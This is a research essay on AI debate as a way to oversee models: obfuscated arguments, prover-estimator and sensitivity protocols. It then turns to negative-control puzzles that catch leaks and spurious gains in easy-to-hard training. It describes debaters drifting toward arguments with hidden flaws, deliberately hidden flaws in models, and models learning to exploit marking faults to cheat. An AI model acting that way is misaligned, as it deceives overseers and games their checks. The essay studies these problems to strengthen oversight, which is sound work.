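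Factoring supplies facts that nobody can find out in a reasonable time, whereas the physics version relies on facts that neither debater knows. The physics version should therefore be easier to defeat, since a better physicist, or the same one with an afternoon and a simulation, might settle whether A is true. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes answered that the team had not tested this systematically. The experiments are therefore good evidence that debaters can baffle opponents of similar ability, but much weaker evidence that the flaws would be hard to find for someone with more skill or time.

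Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if random checking would expose a false one. Random checking works if the argument is short, or if it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and supports its answer with a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one.

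The prover receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches the estimator's first guess. After that, it names the direction of the error in the estimator's probabilities. It gains points in proportion to the error if it names the direction correctly, and loses points if it doesn't. In the final round, the error is the difference between the estimator's probability and the human's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the inconsistency between the estimator's new probabilities and its previous one.

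Suppose a lying prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. It also gains nothing on average by objecting that 90% is too high.

When they announced the protocol, its designers compared this problem to reviewing a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't locate them, and the programmer who wrote it probably can't either. In an ordinary debate, a reviewer who couldn't name a bug would lose, but an estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the parts work. A prover whose code is sound can respond with many reliable tests, which together show that the code is likely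 to be correct even if any one test proves little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about the prover's expected payoff. A prover that tells the truth, and can support it with a suitable argument, is guaranteed a minimum payoff on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does:

$$\text{payoff} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of rounds of breaking claims down and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. For any prover at all, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the average payoff down to

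$$\text{payoff} \le \frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that is right about half the questions therefore earns at most about half of what an honest one is guaranteed.

The second result holds however obscure the prover's subclaims are, but the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because it consults the true answers at every step. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the problem of finding natural assumptions under which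 a faster procedure would work.

The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being different from what the prover thinks, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of its authors later found and fixed. An honest prover that has only an unstable argument can lose even though it is right, because the protocol can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one and rejects both.

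### How many errors overturn the conclusion

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of fragility determines how much checking an argument needs. In its main example, a system claims that most published papers on a question support some assumption. Suppose it says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the majority is really on the other side, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or misreported. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and about a 95% chance after ten picks.

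Now suppose the system claims only 50 of the 99. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, but checking ten of the 50 would find it only 20% of the time, so the opponent has to check all 50 to be sure. In the new protocol, the opponent can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case the system that made it loses immediately.

This protocol is simpler than prover-estimator debate and has stronger guarantees. The opponent follows one procedure that works against any strategy, and the result holds for every question rather than on average. The opponent only has to understand how the claims combine to support the conclusion, and doesn't need to know which claims are false.

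The amount of work depends on the same two numbers as before. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in $4^5$ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a false answer, so the judge would need several thousand debates to be confident. Checking every claim, with 99 claims under each, would take about 9.5 billion judgements. But if a conclusion requires all 99 claims to be true at every level, $\rho$ is 99 and debate saves no work.

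Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human's judgement on a claim is to ask. This is the closest formal match between debate and a key search. When any single error would ruin an argument, its critic has to search claim by claim. Unlike the difficulty of breaking a cipher, this result doesn't rest on an unproven assumption. But it applies to a critic that starts with no idea which claims are doubtful. An experienced reviewer usually has some idea, and the proof doesn't show how much that would help.

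The sensitivity rule works well on RSA-2048. The claim that a million ranges contain no factors fails if any one of them contains a factor, so the dishonest debater loses before anyone looks for one. But a debater defending a correct mathematical proof with a hundred indispensable steps also loses, because the proof would fail if any one step did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might ask for machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and keep debate for questions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

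### Barnes's two hopes

Barnes admired the technical work but replied to the 2025 announcement that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always been concerned with how to tell certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She also thought the protocol would not solve the examples in her original post with Christiano.

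One of the two broad reasons for hope she saw was that the problem may rarely come up in practice. Her method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary statements, given some fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Or there may usually be a compact and stable argument for anything the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have won if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

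She thinks counterexamples to that last idea are easy to find, though they may be uncommon. One, from Christiano, is that a model could learn to translate a language from a large body of text without ever seeing a translation. The model might know what a sentence means but have no short argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language.

She also hopes for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. In the RSA-2048 example, the debaters understand the mathematics behind the primality test well enough to recognise a false lemma quickly, but they have no comparable understanding of where the factors lie. A judge who could detect this difference could trust the long proof and dismiss the list of ranges. The protocol still wouldn't cover anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

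Planted instances, which are problems built around a known answer, might help to detect the difference. Before prover-estimator debate, researchers considered letting the honest debater multiply two primes she chose and give the product to a fresh copy of her opponent. If the copy claims that a range contains no factors when she knows it contains one, she has caught it making a claim it can't support. The copy must not be able to tell her number from the original, or it could answer "I don't know" only to hers. Planting also doesn't work for every problem. For example, nobody knows how to produce a text whose SHA-256 hash is all zeros, so nobody can plant that puzzle.

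### Whether surprising facts have reasons

Christiano has raised a conjecture that expresses a similar hope mathematically. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's observation that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

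The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that map strings of $3n$ bits to strings of the same length, with no two inputs sharing an output. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in $10^{445}$.

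A circuit with this property presumably has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that for every circuit with the property, a fast checking program will accept some reasonably short text as an explanation, while for 99% of random circuits the program won't accept any text.

If the conjecture is true, it would support the hope that people can explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure, which matters for arguments such as "this model never does X". Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that in experiments with small circuits generated in a particular way, the structure responsible for the property was very obvious. This is only mildly encouraging, because small circuits leave little room for obscure explanations. A sceptic could answer that large circuits might have the property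 for reasons nobody could state briefly. AISI lists the conjecture as an open problem. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, so a sceptic also has more ways to refute it.

The Alignment Research Center wrote that a disproof might lead it to change its research direction. It has since moved to a more concrete goal anyway, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling would allow.

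The conjecture would also leave some of the difficulty in place, because it implies only that a short reason exists, not that anyone can find it. For example, the factors of RSA-2048 are a short, easily checked reason why it is not prime, but nobody can find them. With a good hash function, researchers don't even expect a surprise that needs explaining. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), earlier work from the same organisation, considers the probability that SHA-256 outputs all zeros and notes that an argument that changed the estimate by as much as $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

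### When the resemblance holds

Finding a flaw can resemble solving a cryptographic puzzle if someone has deliberately made the flaw hard to find. Random testing soon finds an accidental bug that depends on only five of a program's 100 settings, but a saboteur can write one that depends on all 100. Researchers have also shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some deliberately hidden flaws in models and programs cannot feasibly be detected by inspection. AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage to an argument than intentional ones and asks for a way to make that idea precise.

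Training can select for arguments with hard-to-find flaws even if nobody intends it to. A system rewarded for winning debates will tend to produce whatever arguments its opponents fail to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes and Christiano's experiments, and think that debates may drift towards it in some settings.

A long argument that any single error would ruin can also resemble a cryptographic puzzle, even without an adversary. AISI thinks that most computations will in practice contain at least one step where an error would ruin the result. For example, a system may misread the question and then gather 20 independent pieces of evidence for the answer to a different one. If there is only one such step and the supervisor knows where it is, the supervisor can check it carefully. This is harder when there are hundreds and none looks more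 doubtful than the rest.

Nobody has measured how common such arguments are. One could start with retracted papers and withdrawn code changes, and count how many claims each conclusion rested on and how many errors were needed to overturn it. This would roughly show how fragile conclusions are in ordinary work, but it would miss flaws that nobody has found.

Debate experiments could test the adversarial case more directly. Barnes favours studies in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question, and would check whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. In the same exchange, another researcher said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. In one proposed set of questions, the judge must decide whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, but only the debaters can see the proof. They would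 have to argue about which proof is most natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

To test the comparison with cryptography, an experimenter would learn most by measuring how much longer fresh experts take to find the flaw as arguments get longer. The experimenter could collect false arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 claims, some containing honest mistakes and others built by a debater trying to win. If the time grows in proportion to the number of claims, the experts are searching blindly, as they would if they were checking a list of ranges for a prime factor. If it grows much more slowly, they have some sense of where to look, and the experimenter can test whether practice on short arguments improves that sense.

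## Using structureless puzzles as negative controls

A model that does well on hard puzzles with no structure to learn probably got the answers without solving them. The same flaw in the experiment may also be inflating its scores on the tasks the experimenter cares about.

Laboratories routinely run negative controls, and Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, urged epidemiologists to do the same. Epidemiologists often can't assign a medicine at random. People who take it may differ in health or habits from those who don't, so a difference in their later health may have nothing to do with the medicine. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide to research with health records, describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers included broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy as negative controls, because nobody believes they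 cause the disease. Two of the three were significantly associated with it, which suggested that the study was biased.

A positive control guards against the opposite mistake. Researchers in Wales looked for blood clots and bleeding after COVID-19 vaccination (*Risk of thrombocytopenic, haemorrhagic and thromboembolic disorders following COVID-19 vaccination*). They used hip fractures, which a vaccine is unlikely to cause, as a negative control, and known vaccine reactions such as anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) as a positive control. If those reactions had not become more common after vaccination, the researchers would have had reason to doubt that their records could reveal any side effect.

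Two pieces of advice from epidemiology also apply to AI experiments. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends deciding in advance which bias the control should detect and in which direction that bias would push the result. The control must also be open to the same bias as the main study.

### Random answers and random rewards

Machine learning researchers have made negative controls by replacing correct answers with random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly labelled each photograph in a standard set of small images from ten categories. A network called Inception learned the random label of every training picture. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing, compared with 86% to 89% after training on correct labels. A larger version memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels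 from 1,000 categories.

A model trained on hard puzzles may memorize all their answers without being able to solve a new one. If a tenth of the yes/no questions in a test also appeared in training, memory alone would raise the score from 50% to 55%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to check how much probes memorise. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs correctly may be reading the grammar from the model's activations, or it may have learned the grammar itself. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The flexible probe was much better at memorising, so its success on the real task was weaker evidence about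 the model.

These controls proved hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is quite unlike natural language, because the best strategy for it is to memorise every word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe unexpectedly scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, although other tests had suggested it did little learning of its own. The researchers concluded that success on random answers might not come only from the probe. A puzzle control avoids the problem of memorised words if no question appears in both training and testing.

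Random rewards produced a more surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points. Giving every answer a reward of zero changed nothing, as expected, so the training program passed that check. Llama and OLMo models rarely gained from random rewards, and some got worse.

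Putting these figures into the formula for the supervision gap recovered shows that coin-toss rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct rewards. That is within the range that Hase and colleagues reported for training on easy questions. Their experiments used a different model and mostly a different method, so this doesn't show that their result was spurious. But a study that compares only untrained models, models trained on easy questions and models trained on hard questions can't measure how much of the gain depended on the easy answers being correct.

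In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues blame a limit that the training method places on each update. In the usual setting, the limit applies once a word's probability has moved more than 20% from its starting value. Random rewards move the probability up and down, and when it passes that threshold in either direction, the limit causes further updates to pull it back on average. For a word that starts at 50%, the limit applies below 40% and above 60%. For one that starts at 85%, it applies below 68% and above 102%. No probability can reach 102%, so a likely word is sometimes pulled up but never pulled down. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

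One such habit was reasoning in Python code that the model couldn't run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain, because if those two success rates had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have added only 11.5 percentage points.

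Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had seen the MATH-500 test in training. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a more recent set. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training text. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's answers to these problems, while random rewards did not reliably improve them.

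They conclude that memorised problems were the main cause, but others disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, argues that its training problems were not among Qwen's listed sources, though this doesn't settle whether the test problems were. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, considers the question open. It reports that researchers have also seen gains on models other than Qwen, and that some think the update limit is too weak to explain them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), models trained with random rewards on strings of random text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt began with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

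These experiments removed the information from the rewards, but the model might still have known how to solve the test problems. Random rewards could therefore have a real effect on its score. A negative control needs test questions on which neither existing knowledge nor better habits can help.

### Building the control

A search of preprints found no easy-to-hard study that included hard questions with pseudorandom answers, but a single search could easily miss one. The closest is probably Hase and colleagues' test of answer format, which checks one possible cause of a gain but wouldn't detect a leaked answer key.

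The design below is therefore an illustration, not a published method. For each question, the model receives a string of 30 bits and must answer yes or no. Easy strings contain seven 1s and hard strings contain fifteen. The experimenter secretly picks three positions. For every easy string, the correct answer is yes if those positions contain an odd number of 1s.

The hard strings have two answer keys. In the positive control, the answers follow the same rule as those for the easy strings. In the negative control, the experimenter encrypts each string with a block cipher under a secret 128-bit key, and the answer is yes if the first bit of the result is 1. If the cipher is as secure as cryptographers believe, no efficient learner can predict these answers better than chance, even from labelled examples.

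The two controls use the same easy training material and hard questions. Training only on easy strings gives a model no information about which answer key the experimenter will use, so one training run can serve for both controls. The table shows the scores to expect if the experiment has no faults.

| Model | Hard strings, parity answers | Hard strings, pseudorandom answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 50% | About 50% |
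| Trained on easy strings | Well above 50% | About 50% |
| Trained on easy strings with shuffled answers | About 50% | About 50% |
| Trained on hard strings with the matching answers | Well above 50% | About 50% |

Before looking at the hard strings, the experimenter should test the model trained on easy strings on new easy ones. Otherwise, a poor score on the hard strings might only mean that the training failed. The pass mark needs to be high, because a model that wrongly answered yes whenever it saw any 1 in a secret position would still score 88% on easy strings and 61% on hard ones. A pilot study would also have to confirm that networks trained on strings with few 1s apply the rule to other strings.

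The hard strings used for training must not include any test strings, which is easy to arrange because there are about 155 million strings with fifteen 1s. Training on unpredictable answers may still change the model. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help or harm a network when it later learns something else. The experimenter should therefore start each condition from a fresh copy of the original model.

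Shuffling the easy answers shows how much of an improvement comes from training of any kind. This control matters most for the real task, where it could have revealed a model that, like Qwen, improves whatever the rewards are. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses shuffled answers as its default control. A stricter version changes the answers to half of the prompts but keeps the same words and the same balance of difficulty. This rules out the possibility that a model has only learned which words are common.

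### Coin tosses or cryptography

An experimenter could toss a coin for each hard answer and store the results in a file. Nobody could then predict the answers from the questions, and this wouldn't depend on any assumption about ciphers, so coin tosses are the safer choice for a simple yes/no test.

Cryptography is worth the extra effort when the answer has to be determined by the question. With pseudorandom answers, the experimenter needs to store only the key, so there is no answer file to leak. Another researcher with the key can reproduce every answer and check the marking.

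A hash puzzle has the further advantage that anyone can check a proposed solution. For yes/no questions, the experimenter can ask for a hard-core bit of the hidden text instead. These puzzles suit tests of AI agents that write and run programs, because an agent can know how the puzzle works and still be unable to solve it.

The experimenter has to decide in advance what each model may use. In the simplest version, the model answers each question once, without tools. If it can run code, every condition should have the same programs, running time and file access, and the experimenter should log every command. Internet access would create many more ways for an answer to reach the model.

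She also needs to limit the number of attempts. Some studies count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct, but a model that guesses at random on a yes/no question would almost always pass this way. Telling the model that its answer was wrong is just as bad, because that reveals the right one.

### Why the supervision gap recovered breaks down

All three scores in the supervision gap recovered should be 50% on the negative control, which makes the ratio zero over zero. In a real test, chance will separate the scores slightly, and each is then equally likely to be the middle one. The ratio is between 0% and 100% when the easy-trained score is in the middle, above 100% when the hard-trained score is, and negative when the untrained score is. So about a third of experiments on a puzzle with nothing to learn would give a believable figure between 0% and 100%. The median result is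 50%, and about 43% of experiments would give more than 70%. Averaging the ratio over many experiments doesn't help, because it follows a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values keep the average from converging.

The ratio can even reach 100% for a reason other than luck. Suppose the untrained model gives a valid yes or no to only 60% of the questions, and the marking program counts the rest as wrong. The model will score about 30%. Training on either easy or hard strings teaches it to answer in the right form, which raises the score to 50%. Easy training then seems to recover the whole gap, though neither trained model does better than chance.

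Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official prompt format made it much worse at mathematics before training, so some of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model given a few solved examples in its prompt.

For the negative control, the experimenter should therefore compare each raw score with 50%, which she knows exactly, and count invalid answers separately. The ratio can still be useful in the positive control, provided that hard training clearly works. Hard training can fail on real tasks too. In one of the format tests by Hase and colleagues, Llama-2 70B gained nothing from hard trivia examples, so the ratio would have been meaningless there as well.

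### How many puzzles to use

With 1,000 yes/no questions, the standard error of a score at chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a score above 53.1% or below 46.9% is surprising. A score well below 50% deserves as much attention as one well above it. A model can't be wrong that often without some information about the answers, and the experimenter may have swapped yes and no somewhere.

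The test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Here that is 4.4 percentage points, so the test will usually catch a fault that raises accuracy from 50% to 54.4%. Detecting a one-point rise with the same reliability would take about 19,600 questions. New puzzles cost almost nothing to make, so the main expense is running the model.

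False alarms become more likely as the number of tests grows. If an experimenter checks 20 models at the 5% standard, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look suspicious by luck. She can raise the threshold to 548 correct answers out of 1,000 to bring the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%. She can also repeat any suspicious test with new questions.

Lucky guesses are far less likely when answers are longer. A model that makes one guess at each of 1,000 puzzles with 64-bit answers has about 1 chance in 18 quadrillion of getting any of them right. A single correct answer obtained without search is therefore decisive evidence of something other than luck.

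A model that can check its guesses needs a stricter test. If it tries a billion candidates a second for a day on each of the 1,000 puzzles, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of solving at least one. With 128-bit secrets, that chance is negligible.

Tests with short answers and tests with long answers also detect different faults. If 2% of the answers leak in full, the score on yes/no questions rises by only one percentage point, which a test with 1,000 questions will probably miss. With 64-bit answers, the model would get about 20 of the 1,000 puzzles exactly right. If the model has only a faint clue to every answer, it may never get all 64 bits right, but the experimenter can detect the clue by marking each bit separately. A thousand answers contain 64,000 bits, enough to detect an effect of about 0.6 percentage points. This works with pseudorandom answers, where every bit is unpredictable,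 but not with every one-way function, since some reveal part of the input.

### When a model succeeds anyway

If a model scores well on the negative control, the experimenter should first repeat the test with new puzzles to rule out luck. If the model scores well again, she can change one part of the experiment at a time.

| Possible cause | Change that should end the success |
|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Keep the answers on a machine that the model can't reach |
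| Predictable random numbers | Take new secrets from a secure source of random numbers |
| A fault in the marking program | Mark the same answers with a program written by someone else |
| Unnoticed search | Make the secrets 20 bits longer |
| An error in the cipher's code | Use a different team's code for the same cipher |
| A real attack on the cipher | Use an unrelated cipher |

Something as simple as the order of the puzzles can give away the answers, for example if all those with the answer yes come first. The secret might also be easy to guess. If a program chose it from the time of day in seconds, there would be only 86,400 possibilities, and a model that could run code would find the right one almost immediately. Transformers have learned to predict small versions of some ordinary random-number generators, so the experimenter shouldn't use those generators either.

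The experimenter can quickly check the yes/no test for a marking fault by choosing a new secret key after the model has submitted its answers, then re-marking those answers against the new key. No leak, search or attack could have revealed a key that didn't exist yet, so if the model still scores well above 50%, the fault must be in the marking. For instance, the marking program may accept an answer that contains both "yes" and "no".

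Blind search can be recognised by how quickly its chance of success falls as the secret gets longer. Adding 20 bits makes it about a million times less likely to succeed. A leaked answer works just as well for a long secret as for a short one. A real attack may also become less effective as the secret gets longer, but usually more slowly than blind search.

The experimenter should suspect a bug in her own software before a weakness in the cipher. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, most of the full-strength schemes that language models broke had programming errors in the supplied code. But real attacks do happen, as the one on HAWK showed. If the model still succeeds after every other change in the table, she should ask a cryptographer to look at the result before announcing that the experiment was faulty.

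### What a score at chance leaves open

Every training method, good or bad, should score 50% on the negative control, so that score doesn't show that easy-to-hard training fails on tasks where there is something to learn. Only the positive control and the real task can show whether a method works.

The score doesn't prove the experiment is sound either. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that two biases can cancel each other out, and this could easily happen with puzzles. Suppose a tenth of the answers leak and the model gives invalid answers to another tenth of the questions. It gets all of the first group right, none of the second and half of the rest, and so scores exactly 50%. Counting invalid answers separately would expose the problem.

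A result from one model may not apply to another. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the answer that triggers a marking error can't exploit that error. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to cheat even after the researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size learned to. The experimenter should therefore repeat the control for each new model.

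Reinforcement learning may make the control more sensitive. A model can earn rewards on solvable problems by solving them, but on a puzzle with nothing to learn, it can beat chance only by exploiting a fault. Training should then strengthen any exploit the model finds. This is plausible but untested. However, a capable model might recognise that the puzzle is hopeless and stop searching, and so miss faults it would have found on a real task.

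The control should resemble the real task as closely as possible, so that the same faults can affect both. For example, Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000, roughly the level of a strong club player. A matching negative control could use the same positions, files and marking program, but ask a yes/no question about each position and use a cipher to set the correct answer. This would catch a fault in the files or the marking that a separate test with bit strings might miss.

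Even this control couldn't detect memorised chess solutions, because its answers would be new. On MATH-500, likewise, a control with fresh pseudorandom answers would have come out at 50%, although Qwen could recite more than half of the real test problems from their opening words. An experimenter would have to test for memorisation directly, as Wu and colleagues did by giving the model unfinished problems.
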